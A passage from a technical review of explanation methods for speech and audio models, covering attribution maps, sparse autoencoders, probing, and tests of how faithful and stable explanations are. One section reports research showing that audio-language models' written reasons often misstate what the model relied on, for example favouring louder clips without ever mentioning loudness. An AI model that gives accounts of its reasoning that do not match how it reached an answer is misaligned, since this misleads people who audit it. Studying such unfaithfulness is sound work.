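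1. Multiply each weight by the size of its gradient, so that attention with little influence on the token's probability counts for little.
2. Measure how widely each head spreads its weights aₜ over the T frames, using the entropy H = −Σ aₜ ln aₜ.
3. Average the heads in each layer, giving each one the weight (1 − H/ln T)^(1/τ), where the user sets τ.
4. Combine the layers by attention rollout.
5. Optionally, switch off each layer's attention to the audio in turn, and give more weight to the layers whose loss makes the token less likely.

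With four frames and τ = 1, a head that attends to a single frame gets a weight of 1, one that divides its attention equally between two frames gets ½, and one that spreads it equally over all four gets 0. A head can concentrate on a frame that doesn't matter, which step 1 is meant to catch. But that step ignores the gradient's sign, so a high score can mark evidence against a token as well as for it.

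The paper tested LEAF-X on two recognisers, Whisper-large-v3 and Canary-Qwen-2.5B. It removed the highest-scoring frames to see how fast confidence fell, compared the scores with when each word was spoken, and checked whether the scores stayed similar under slight noise. The abstract reports 32% better faithfulness. On Whisper, LEAF-X had a deletion score of 0.45, against 0.51 for the best competing method (lower is better), but this gap of 0.06 is within the range of estimated variation between runs, 0.03 to 0.07. The two methods located words about equally well (0.72 for LEAF-X, 0.73 for the other). LEAF-X was more clearly ahead on stability, at 0.78 against 0.72. The paper describes LEAF-X as a support for audits rather than a guarantee of trustworthy behaviour, and did not test it with users.

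Audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings or describe them in text, also write one token at a time. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) presents STAG, a method that adds frequency to the explanation. For a word such as "beep", STAG applies the model's own output layer to the internal vector at each moment of the audio to get a score for "beep". It then removes ten frequency bands from the recording, one at a time, and measures how far the word's probability falls. It multiplies the score for each moment by the score for each band to produce a map of time and frequency, which takes only ten extra runs of the model.

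This multiplication can make the map mark sounds that did not occur. If a low beep follows a high one, both moments and both frequency bands score highly, so the map also marks a low beep at the start and a high one at the end.

Cascone and colleagues tested STAG on descriptions of sound events, not on speech. On four datasets, its maps overlapped the annotated times of the events by 39% to 54%, while the best of ten other methods on each dataset reached 30% to 42%. The datasets have no frequency annotations, so the researchers could judge the frequencies marked in the maps only by eye and by deleting the marked regions. Deleting the region for an event cut the probability of its words to about 40% of the original on average, and 59.5% of events disappeared from the new description. But the probability of other events' words also fell, to about 57% of the original. The deleted regions contained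 37% of the sound energy, so some of the effect may come simply from damaging the recording.

### A model's own reasons

An audio-language model can also give written reasoning for its answer, which anyone can read. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested whether the written reasoning of two such models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, reflects how they reach their answers. The reasoning did influence the answers, which often changed when the researchers cut it short or inserted mistakes, and almost always stayed the same when they only paraphrased it.

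The written reasoning was less closely connected to the audio. On one benchmark, the reasoning that Audio Flamingo 3 produced for complete silence scored 3.65 out of 5 for similarity to its reasoning for the real recording. Some similarity is expected because the question was the same, but Qwen2.5-Omni more often wrote that it could hear nothing. So the written reasons can explain how a model got from its description of the sound to its answer without explaining how it got the description.

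In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about that first step. Their benchmark has 7,000 yes/no questions about artificial sound scenes, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. They estimated Shapley values for half-second windows rather than collecting verbal reasons, and counted an answer as grounded if the relevant sounds received more attribution per second than the clip as a whole.

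Five models answered 55% to 78% of the basic questions correctly. Of their wrong answers, 67% to 73% were grounded, about the same share as among all answers. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models usually find the right sounds and then misinterpret them. If so, a model could truthfully write that it based its answer on the bark and the slam and still have their order wrong. The standard for grounding is low, though. The scenes have plain background noise, so a model that responds to any distinct sound will often meet it. The researchers also warn that Shapley values are not a causal account of a model's reasoning, and that their estimates of these values are too rough to interpret for single answers.

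Correct answers can also rest on doubtful evidence. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (Zhang, Li and Du, 2026) describes a different test, also named TRACE, that deletes one sound at a time from a mixture. Qwen3-Omni correctly reported a creaking door in a recording that also contained footsteps. Its score for the creak was 3.63 with both sounds, 2.87 without the creak, and 0.88 without the footsteps. The model was therefore more confident of a creak when the creak was removed than when it was the only sound left. Among 18,911 correct answers from eight models, 6.3% had this kind of conflict.

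*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines the verbal reasons given by models that judge speech quality. When one of two otherwise identical clips was 6 decibels louder, all five models that compared pairs tended to prefer it, by 58% to 42% on average. UniSRM, one of these models, never mentioned loudness in its reasons. Across the models, reasons mostly used general words such as "naturalness" and "prosody", whatever the researchers had changed. Huo and colleagues counted words, so they can't rule out that "prosody" sometimes referred to the right cue, or that a model registered a cue without naming it.

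A model's verbal reason is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on the recording. If a model writes that it preferred a clip for its natural intonation, an easy way to check this is to make the other clip louder and ask again.

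## Global explanations of speech models and the place of speech methods in the taxonomy

A global explanation of a loan model can average over applicants because "income" means the same thing for all of them. Sample 5,000 of a recording has no fixed meaning, because it may fall in a vowel in one recording and in silence in the next. Averaging attributions at each position would mix these unrelated sounds, and the same problem occurs with pixels in images. A global explanation of a speech model therefore needs units that recur across recordings, such as words, phonemes or acoustic properties. The dataset-wide averages by Pastor and colleagues already use acoustic properties that every recording has, namely pitch, speed and noise.

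### Pooling attributions by phoneme

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Phonetics*, pooled SPES maps over vowels, fricatives (hissing sounds such as [s] and [f]) and plosives (sounds such as [t] and [b], which a speaker makes by blocking the air and then releasing it). Their recogniser was a Conformer, a common current design that combines convolution with attention. The recordings came from TIMIT and contained 450 sentences, each read by seven speakers. The researchers kept only the 2,191 recordings, out of 3,150, that the recogniser transcribed without errors, so that they could match every word in a transcript to a hand-marked stretch of audio. They then proceeded as follows:

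1. Compute a SPES map for every token, and merge the maps of tokens that belong to one word by taking the highest score at each cell.
2. Keep only the top 3% of cells.
3. Use the hand-marked times to cut out the part of the map that belongs to each phoneme.
4. Measure time coverage, the share of a phoneme's frames that contain at least one of these cells.
5. Measure spectral match, or how often a formant, or the strongest frequency of a consonant, falls on one of them.

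Time coverage was close to 100% for vowels. For plosives, median coverage was 100% during the release but lower during the near-silent closure before it. Among fricatives, coverage was higher for [s], [z] and [sh] than for [f] and [v]. The table shows the average spectral match.

| Acoustic property | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First formant of vowels | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
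| Third formant | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| Spectral peak of fricatives | 40.8% | 39.7% |
| Spectral peak of plosive releases | 57.1% | 61.0% |

On average, the recogniser seems to rely most on the first two formants, as human listeners do, but match rates vary widely between phonemes. In men's speech, the first formant matched 96.5% of the time for the vowel in "cat" but only 42.7% for the one in "tea". The burst matched 72.5% of the time for [t] and 22.1% for [p].

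Loudness could explain part of this pattern. The first two formants are usually louder than the next two, releases are louder than closures, and [s] is louder than [f], so a map that marked the loudest cells would produce a similar ranking. The paper doesn't make that comparison.

The first formant matched less often for women than for men in all 11 vowels, and the second in nine. For plosive releases, the match was better for women. Fucci and colleagues suggest that the model captures men's vowels more effectively. But some of the vowel gap may come from the measurements, because formants are harder to measure in high voices, where the harmonics that reveal them are further apart. The study can't show whether the gap leads to more mistakes on women's speech, because it left out every recording with a mistake.

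### Average activations for each phoneme

Attributions can also be pooled with activations to study the layers in between. Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, took the idea from brain research, where scientists repeat a stimulus many times, line up the measurements at the moment it occurs, and average them to remove unrelated activity. Their network had 11 convolutional layers and turned spectrograms into letters. For one phoneme and one layer, the method works like this:

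1. For every occurrence of the phoneme, compute the layer's activations and the gradient of the predicted letter's score with respect to them.
2. Centre each occurrence on the moment when activation times absolute gradient is largest.
3. Average the activations over all occurrences, and subtract the average over the whole dataset.
4. Multiply the result by the average gradient, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that activations with little influence on the output count for little.

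If a neuron averages 0.9 for [t] and 0.5 over all the data, and its rescaled gradient is 0.5, its value in the profile is (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.2.

The method produced recognisable phonetic patterns when applied to the input. The profile for the vowel in "father" had formants at about 700 and 1,200 Hz, the one for "cat" had them at about 700 and 1,900 Hz, and the one for [t] showed a sudden drop at all frequencies. Inside the network, similar phonemes formed sensible groups only from layer 10 onwards. The deeper layers also separated phonemes better than they separated letters, although the network's task was to write letters.

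The profiles fade to zero away from the centre, so Krug and Stober conclude that the network uses only part of the audio available to it. Their alignment weakens this conclusion, because centring each occurrence on its most important moment guarantees a peak there, and averaging blurs any cue whose distance from that moment varies.

*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) uses a simpler method. It locates phonemes by forced alignment and counts how often each neuron is among the most active 1% while a given phoneme is spoken.

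Neither kind of profile shows how a neuron affects the output. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) tested this effect by switching off neurons in a general audio network trained on unlabelled recordings. Switching off 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech made a classifier worse at recognising those emotions, while switching off 22 random ones had smaller, scattered effects. In music, however, switching off the neurons shared by classical and jazz improved the recognition of country and pop. The sounds that activate a neuron therefore do not reliably show which predictions depend on it.

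### Probing speech models layer by layer

Most probing work on speech concerns self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn from recordings without transcripts. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020) describes two typical probes, a linear phoneme classifier that makes a prediction for every frame and a linear speaker classifier that first averages the features over the whole utterance. Repeating a probe at each layer shows where the information is easiest to extract.

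*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021) uses statistical measures instead of training classifiers. *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) extends this to 11 models with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. Phonetic and word information peaked in different layers in different models, and the pattern was related to what each model had learned to predict. Layers with more of this information worked better for speech recognition, and a single middle layer could match or beat all the layers together. These results are useful to developers, who often need to choose a layer to build on, but they don't show that the original model uses the information.

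*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (Diwan, Harwath and Choi, 2026) examines text-to-speech (TTS) models that imitate a voice from a short sample. It shows that how well features predict an acoustic property can differ sharply from how much steering with them changes it. In one of the models, Qwen3-TTS, two sparse autoencoder features were enough to predict an utterance's duration well, but steering with them barely changed it. At a later layer, two features predicted the balance between high and low frequencies poorly, yet steering with them shifted it.

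### AudioSAE

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which about 50 were active per frame. The training data was roughly 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

To test whether the features depended on the random seed, the researchers trained the HuBERT autoencoders again with a different seed. They counted a feature as recovered if the second autoencoder had a feature such that the frames where both were active made up more than half of the frames where either was active.

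| HuBERT layer | Features recovered on speech | Share of 6,144 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

The abstract reports that over 50% of features remain consistent across seeds, but this holds for only two of the five layers, and the paper doesn't report this comparison for Whisper. On environmental sounds, no layer reached 50%. A feature from an early layer may therefore reflect a particular training run more than HuBERT itself.

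The researchers also tried to erase a concept, the vowel "A", using recordings of people saying English letters. They removed features, starting with those that best distinguished "A" from other vowels, and retrained a classifier after each removal. The classifier could hardly recognise "A" after they had removed 1,152 features, or 19%. It still recognised the other vowels well until they had removed more than 27%, so the features for different vowels are partly separate.

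One or two features were enough to recognise a vowel, so the other thousand or so mostly repeated the same information. The same kind of redundancy that makes single acoustic cues look unimportant also exists inside the model. The number of features that had to be removed also depended on the classifier. With regularisation, which limits how freely a classifier can use weak evidence, removing 160 to 400 features was enough to stop it from recognising the vowel. Aparin and colleagues prefer the larger figure because the regularised classifier may have missed information that was still there.

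Their most practical result was reducing hallucinations, the fluent sentences Whisper sometimes produces when nobody is speaking. They found the 100 features that best predicted false speech detections and shifted them in the opposite direction. Averaged over three collections of noise, false detections fell from 37% to 11%, while word errors on clean speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the shift almost eliminated false detections, but word errors rose to 98.4%.

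### Hallucinations in two sizes of Whisper

A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), used fewer features (25 for the small model and 10 for the large one) and added tests in Chinese. The English figures are for clean audiobook speech.

| Model | Hallucination rate on noise | English word errors | Chinese character errors |
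|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unchanged | 72.63% | 3.50% | 21.96% |
| Small, steered at layer 12 | 14.11% | 4.45% | 79.01% |
| Large-v3, unchanged | 86.88% | 2.11% | 9.29% |
| Large-v3, steered at layer 32 | 29.03% | 2.38% | 42.87% |
| Large-v3, steered at layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 59.92% |

Steering the large model at a second layer gained less than two points and raised English word errors by more than one point, so steering layer 32 alone looks like the better choice. Neither setting is usable for Chinese. The researchers suggest that the autoencoders learned too little about Chinese speech to reconstruct it. That is probably part of the reason, because inserting an autoencoder without steering already raised Chinese errors. But steering raised them much further, so the chosen features evidently affect more than hallucinations.

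Both studies identify hallucinations from Whisper's internal probabilities rather than from the transcripts. Whisper uses these probabilities to filter out segments, but they don't show how much invented text remains.

### Naming hidden features

A feature that changes the output still needs a label before it can explain anything to a user. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the language model Gemini text, one-second clips of speech, or both that strongly activated each feature of CosyVoice3, and asked what the examples had in common. Gemini then rated how well new examples fitted each resulting label. Matching examples were rated higher than non-matching ones 92% of the time for text features but only 65% for audio features; guessing would give 50%. These figures may be too high because Gemini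 both wrote and checked the labels.

Steering gave stronger evidence for a few labels. Increasing a feature labelled "laughter" raised the probability of laughter, as measured by a separate model, from 0.015 to 0.791. Steering another feature changed the average length of the speech from 4 seconds to 10.6 seconds in one direction and 2.8 seconds in the other.

Diwan and colleagues used stricter checks on Qwen3-TTS. Gemini had to pick out the one utterance that didn't activate a feature, match new utterances to the label, and produce a similar label from other examples. Of 500 randomly chosen features, 92 passed, compared with 17 of 500 random directions in the same layer. Extending the search to the rest of the layer brought the total to 684. Human listeners matched utterances to labels correctly 64.4% of the time for labels that had passed and 51.0% for those that had failed, where guessing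 would give 50%. The checks select better labels, but many of them must still be rough.

Of the 92 features, 72 describe types of speaker, such as male narrators. The researchers suggest that copying voices requires many such features, or that voices are easier for Gemini to describe than other properties. Another likely reason is that they labelled features from whole utterances. A feature for a common phoneme would be active in nearly all utterances, which leaves little to contrast. Koriagin and colleagues used one-second clips and found features for phonemes, breaths and stuttering. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies models that compress speech, also moves to a shorter unit, training on single frames instead of the utterance averages used in the same group's earlier work.

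Names for neurons can also come from acoustic measurements instead of a language model. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* describes neurons with combinations of terms, such as "noisy and soft". It could validate 7 of 32 neurons in a music genre classifier and 9 of 32 in an instrument classifier, but did not test the method on speech.

### Where the speech methods fit

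The table places the methods from this and earlier sections in the taxonomy, including several that researchers have tested only on sounds other than speech. "Agnostic" and "specific" stand for model-agnostic and model-specific.

| Method | Scope | Applicability | Unit explained | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLIME | Local | Agnostic | Slice of time or frequency | Highlighted slices |
| Wu and colleagues' ASR framework | Local | Agnostic | 32-millisecond frame | Frames sufficient for the transcript |
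| LIME-WS, LIME-TS | Local | Agnostic | Phoneme or short segment | Ranked segments |
| Pastor and colleagues' word masking | Local | Agnostic | Word | Score per word |
| Pastor and colleagues' changes to pitch, speed and noise | Local, or global when averaged | Agnostic | Property of a recording | Score per property |
| Consonant masking | Local, or global when averaged | Agnostic | Consonant | Whether the word is still recognised |
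| SPES and its contrastive version | Local | Agnostic, but needs token probabilities | Spectrogram patch | Heatmap for each token or word |
| Shapley values in TRACE | Local | Agnostic | Half-second window | Score per window |
| LRP on AudioMNIST | Local | Specific | Sample or spectrogram cell | Heatmap |
| Added spectrogram layers | Local | Depends on the attribution method | Spectrogram cell | Heatmap |
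| L-MAC, L2I | Local, from a decoder trained on many recordings | Specific | Part of a spectrogram | Sound |
| Integrated Gradients on WavLM | Local | Specific | 20-millisecond embedding | Curve over time |
| Grad-CAM averaged by phoneme | Global | Specific | Phoneme or pause | Average score |
| LEAF-X | Local | Specific | Frame | Scores for each token |
| STAG | Local | Specific, with extra queries | Moment and frequency band | Heatmap |
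| A model's written reasons | Local | Only models that write text | Whatever the text mentions | Text |
| SPES pooled by phoneme | Global | Agnostic, but needs token probabilities | Phoneme and formant | Percentages |
| Neuron activation profiles | Global | Specific | Phoneme | Average activations |
| Class-specific neurons | Global | Specific | Neuron | Classes that activate it |
| Layer-wise probing | Global | Specific | Layer | Accuracy or correlation |
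| Sparse autoencoders | Global | Specific | Hidden feature | Label and steering effect |

Both local cells contain many methods. The model-agnostic global cell contains few, and all of them average local results. None of these methods fits a surrogate tree to a speech model or draws a partial dependence plot. The closest equivalent to such a plot would be a curve showing how the average prediction changes as the pitch of every recording is shifted by the same, increasing amount. Pastor and colleagues already make the necessary queries, but combine the results into one score. The curve would be more informative than the score for an outside auditor who wants to know how a voice assistant treats high and low voices.

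Scope and applicability also leave out the unit of explanation, which is the difference users are most likely to notice, so a taxonomy for speech needs it as a separate dimension. SoundLIME and word masking have the same scope and applicability, but only word masking can show the owner of a voice assistant which word mattered.

SPES is hard to place in the taxonomy because it needs no gradients or activations, yet it can't explain a commercial service that returns only a transcript. Wu and colleagues' framework can explain such a service. STAG needs both internal vectors and extra queries.

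Written reasons are the hardest to classify. They would be ante-hoc by Sokol and Flach's definition, because the same model produces the answer and the explanation. But a written reason is another output, and it may not match the calculation that led to the answer.

Sparse autoencoders count as global methods only when used as dictionaries of features. Following one feature through a single recording gives a local explanation.

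## How reliable explanations of speech models are

Shen and colleagues tested the reliability of attribution methods for speech by comparing classifiers that differ only in their random seed.

### Nine versions of one classifier

One study fine-tuned the pretrained network wav2vec 2.0 on three tasks, with nine random seeds for each. Two tasks were recognising the speaker and the speaker's gender, using 12,040 recordings of 40 people. The third was identifying the action, object and location in spoken commands. The network's first layers, which turn the waveform into vectors, stayed fixed, so they produced the same vectors for a given recording in every version.

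The researchers tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion on three forms of input: the waveform, the spectrogram, and the vectors from the fixed layers. For LIME and occlusion, they grouped the waveform into spans of 10 milliseconds, the finest resolution they could afford. They then measured inter-seed agreement (ISA) between versions i and j:

ISA = (1/N) Σₙ |top(Aᵢₙ) ∩ top(Aⱼₙ)| / |top(Aᵢₙ)|

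Here Aᵢₙ is the list of scores for recording n in version i, top(·) picks the highest 20% of those scores, and N is the number of recordings. If a recording has ten parts, the top 20% is two parts. If parts 3 and 4 score highest in one version and parts 4 and 7 in another, the agreement is 1/2. Nine versions make 36 pairs, and random scores would give an agreement of about 20%.

Without any grouping, agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations of method and input. LIME was barely above chance in most cases. Integrated Gradients usually did best, but was under 50% on most tasks. Its highest median was about 0.7, for gender with the vectors as input, and the pairs varied widely around that median. The choice of method generally mattered more than the form of the input.

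Shen and colleagues then combined the fine scores by summing them within 20-millisecond frames or averaging them within words. Neither helped, and agreement on the command tasks still didn't exceed 0.6. Agreement on those tasks was much higher when LIME and occlusion masked whole words from the start. This was the only result the researchers considered acceptable, though it is modest because the top 20% of a five-word command is a single word. Agreement was lower for the location than for the action or object, perhaps because several words can reveal the location. No combination was consistently reliable for speaker or gender.

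### Whether equally accurate models use the same cues

This is evidence against the methods only if the nine versions rely on the same parts of a recording. Shen and colleagues assume they do, following a 2020 study of text classifiers. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of work on language models, describes the same kind of test and also treats low consistency between similar models as a sign that explanations are unfaithful.

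The evidence for the assumption is that the versions behave alike. They were at least 99% accurate on every task, and their agreement on the full test sets, measured by Fleiss' κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was at least 0.983. On recordings that at least one version got wrong, κ was only 0.356 for gender and 0.520 to 0.677 for the other tasks. These lower figures are weak evidence against the assumption, because selecting recordings by their errors picks out those on which versions disagree, and a gender classifier with 99.9% accuracy makes only two or three errors on about 2,400 test recordings.

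However, networks that behave similarly may still compute different functions. Integrated Gradients involves no random sampling and depends only on the function a network computes, so two versions that computed the same function would agree perfectly. The low agreement therefore shows that the versions compute different functions. It can't show whether they use different cues on real recordings or differ only in how they respond to inputs that never occur, such as the faint copies of a recording on the path from silence.

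Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, give a reason to take the first possibility seriously. They adapted a speech recogniser on audiobook recordings six times, using a different random seed each time. On new audiobook recordings, the six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, the collection from which Shen and colleagues took their speakers, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed affected little besides the order of the training data and which units dropout switched off. Larger and more varied training sets reduced the differences but did not remove them.

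So models with equal accuracy can differ in ways that the usual test doesn't reveal. But the six runs may have used the same cues on audiobooks and generalised differently. Shen and colleagues tested their classifiers on the same kind of recordings they trained them on, and Ginjala's runs hardly differed in that kind of test.

*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) tests classifiers that detect disorders from speech. Those trained on only the first second of each recording scored about as well as those trained on whole recordings, but their most important features differed substantially. The classifiers thus reached similar accuracy using different cues, although, unlike the nine versions, they were also trained on different data.

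The command tasks provide a partial test of the assumption. When LIME and occlusion masked whole words, the versions mostly agreed on which word mattered, so they probably do rely on the same words. The low agreement of the fine scores averaged by word is therefore unlikely to come from differences between the models. However, the versions could also have agreed because masking the longest word always had the largest effect, regardless of what they had learned. For speaker and gender there is no such evidence, so the low agreement could come from the models, the methods or both.

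*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares explanations of different language models, also compares each model with a repeat run of itself, which is a useful control. In the speech study, this would help only with LIME, because the other three methods return the same scores every time. A better test for them would be to delete the parts that score highest in one version from the input of another. If this hurts the second version as much as deleting its own highest-scoring parts, the two versions probably use the same cues and the attributions are at fault.

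### Scoring small units or masking whole words

In their position paper, Fucci and colleagues advise scoring the smallest units first and combining the scores later. Shen and colleagues' results are evidence against doing this with standard methods. If the errors in the fine scores were independent, averaging over 25 frames would reduce them to a fifth of their size. Agreement did not rise, so either the errors extend across whole words or the fine scores never contained the evidence. Under occlusion, the fine scores could miss the evidence because neighbouring spans are redundant.

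How Shen and colleagues combined the scores may also have contributed. They averaged the scores within each word instead of adding them up, which favours short words. If a word of 30 frames has a total score of 0.6 and a word of 5 frames has a total of 0.2, the averages are 0.02 and 0.04, so the shorter word ranks first. An average over 5 frames is also noisier than one over 30. They also kept the signs, so positive and negative scores within a word could cancel out. Totals would have been fairer to compare with the effect of masking the whole word.

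Fucci and colleagues can still object that Shen and colleagues did not test SPES, which masks patches of a spectrogram. They can also still object to using words as the starting unit, since masking words didn't give reliable results for speaker or gender. Scores that are unreliable for one recording may still be informative when averaged over many. The pooled maps of Fucci, Gaido and colleagues plausibly highlighted the first two formants, but they came from only one trained recogniser, and training with another seed might give different averages.

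Shen and colleagues can argue that, to explain a single command, analysts should mask its words, and that anyone who offers finer detail should first show that the detail is repeatable. The two positions are compatible if analysts treat fine-grained scores as provisional until they check them on another seed.

### LIME on short spans and on phonemes

The two studies gave LIME very different problems, which may explain why it did poorly here while Wu and colleagues' version placed the right segment among the top three for 96% of phonemes. A two-second recording has 200 spans of 10 milliseconds but only 29 of Wu and colleagues' 70-millisecond segments, which are each about as long as a phoneme. Wu and colleagues also masked only a few neighbouring segments at a time, and the evidence for a phoneme is mostly in one place, whereas the evidence for a speaker's identity may be anywhere in the recording.

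The studies also measured success differently. Wu and colleagues compared explanations of one recogniser with the times that linguists marked. Two explanations that highlight different 10-millisecond spans of the same vowel would both pass that test but have low inter-seed agreement.

The number of masks may also matter. Shen and colleagues don't report how many they used, but Captum's *Lime*, the documentation for their software, gives a default of 25 and recommends grouping the input into a small number of features. With 200 spans, 25 results leave most of the weights undetermined, so the explanation depends heavily on which masks the software drew. With five words, 25 random draws include about 17 of the 32 possible masks, enough to fit five weights and an intercept. If the researchers kept the default, this would explain much of LIME's improvement on words. It can't be the full explanation,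 because occlusion uses no random masks and its fine-grained scores were also unreliable.

### Explanations checked against known times

Bolaños and colleagues could check explanations without comparing models, because they knew when each target sound occurred. The targets were the word "little", speech, music, dog sounds, and the bass-drum hits in a sequence of ten drum sounds.

For each recording, they made 3,000 altered copies with 20% to 40% of the sound masked. They then fitted three kinds of surrogate to the model's scores: a linear regression similar to LIME, a version of KernelSHAP, and a random forest. Each surrogate assigned an importance to every 100-millisecond slice. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a slice inside the target sound has a higher importance than one outside it.

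All three surrogates did far better than guessing, and for "little" the average AUC was almost 1. The random forest did best on every task, which suggests that slices interact in ways a linear model can't represent. KernelSHAP did worse when its surrogate had to match the model's output for a fully masked recording, so the researchers dropped that requirement, although the requirement is part of what makes the weights Shapley values.

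For the drums, the best AUC was lower at first, but it rose close to 1 when the researchers counted only the first 0.25 seconds of each hit, where most of the energy is. The ranking of the methods stayed the same. Most of the apparent errors had been slices in which the drum was fading out.

These are good results under favourable conditions. Each task had only 44 to 71 recordings, all of which the model had classified correctly, and the evidence was concentrated in short, distinct sounds. The benchmark also assumes that the model uses nothing outside the target sound.

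The researchers assumed less in another test, in which they added a cough to every "happy" recording in a dataset of emotional speech and trained a classifier on it. This classifier recognised "happy" with an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.761 for one trained and tested without coughs, so it had clearly learned to use them. The random forest explanations located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. Training nine versions on such data would be a good way to repeat Shen and colleagues' experiment, because researchers would know one cue that all the versions share.

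### Emotions across models and datasets

Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025) compared explanations across models and datasets in *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift*. Their method, EmoLIME, applies LIME to eight frequency bands, each 1,000 Hz wide. They used it to explain classifiers that recognize four emotions in three datasets of acted speech, one German and two English. For each dataset, they trained one classifier on hand-designed acoustic features and another on wav2vec 2.0 vectors.

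Hjuler and colleagues then used a statistical test to check whether two sets of band weights could come from the same distribution. They found no significant difference in 8 of 12 comparisons between classifiers for the same dataset, and in 9 of 24 comparisons between datasets. They conclude that EmoLIME is more robust across models than across datasets.

The evidence for this is weak. With only ten recordings per emotion in each set, the test could easily have found no significant difference even if the weights differed. The comparison between datasets also used a separate classifier for each dataset, and if those classifiers learned different cues, faithful explanations should differ. Calling the method less robust assumes that they shouldn't. Shen and colleagues make the same assumption, but with more support.

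The bands are also too wide to support some of the interpretations. Hjuler and colleagues describe high bands as "high-pitch" and link them to happiness, but the basic pitch of every adult voice lies in the lowest band. EmoLIME can show that energy above 3,000 Hz matters, but not that a higher-pitched voice does.

### Machine sounds and the problem with deletion tests

In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions identify the frequencies that affect a model's output, using machine sounds rather than speech. Their test used a model that detects faults in 14 types of machine from their noise. They divided each spectrogram into five bands of 1,600 Hz, set one band at a time to zero, and recorded how much the model's output changed. A faithful method should give more relevance to the bands whose removal changes the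 output most. The table shows the rank correlation between each band's relevance and the change in output when it was removed.

| Method | Overall | Lowest for any machine | Highest for any machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Occlusion had the highest correlation for nine of the 14 machines. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that it has an advantage, because both occlusion and the test remove parts of a spectrogram and record the change in output. Their description does not make clear whether they retrained the model after removing a band. If they did, the change in output partly measures how well a new model performs without that band, which no explanation of the original model could be expected to predict.

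Deletion tests favor occlusion, most clearly when they remove only one part of the input. Such a test measures f(x) − f(x without part i), which is exactly the occlusion score if both replace the part with the same filling. Occlusion then always gets the best possible result, whatever the model does. When the test removes several parts together, interactions between them can make occlusion's ranking less than optimal, but occlusion and the test still share any error caused by the filling.

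Suppose replacing a pause with exact zeros lowers a deepfake detector's score for "genuine" by 0.6, because perfect silence looks artificial, while replacing it with faint room noise lowers the score by only 0.1. Replacing a certain vowel lowers the score by 0.3 with either replacement. Occlusion then ranks the pause first if it uses zeros and the vowel first if it uses room noise. A deletion test with zeros also ranks the pause first, but this agreement shows only that the detector reacts to zeros.

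*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes any faithfulness criterion by three choices: which inputs it compares, how it assesses each comparison, and how it combines the results. Criteria that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently. In the drum task of Bolaños and colleagues' benchmark, for example, KernelSHAP was the best of the three surrogates by a deletion test and the worst by the known times of the hits. All three surrogates learned from masked recordings, so similarity to the deletion test doesn't explain KernelSHAP's change in rank. One possible reason is that removing a single hit can change the count. An explanation that finds one of four hits can then do very well in a deletion test, but it has to find all four to get a high AUC against the known times.

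Bolaños and colleagues also object that deletion tests can reward explanations for marking suppressor variables. A suppressor carries no information about the answer but helps the model interpret something that does. For example, a model might use the hum in a pause to subtract the same hum from the speech. Whether rewarding this is a flaw depends on what the explanation is for. Marking the pause would mislead someone who wants to know where the evidence is, but the model does use the pause, so a faithful explanation should include it.

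Tests that check an explanation against cues at known locations do not reuse the explanation method's filling for deleted audio, but they need annotated or planted cues, which most speech tasks lack. When only a deletion test is possible, an easy precaution is to fill the deleted parts with something the explanation method did not use. In the deepfake example, this would have revealed the mistake about the pause.
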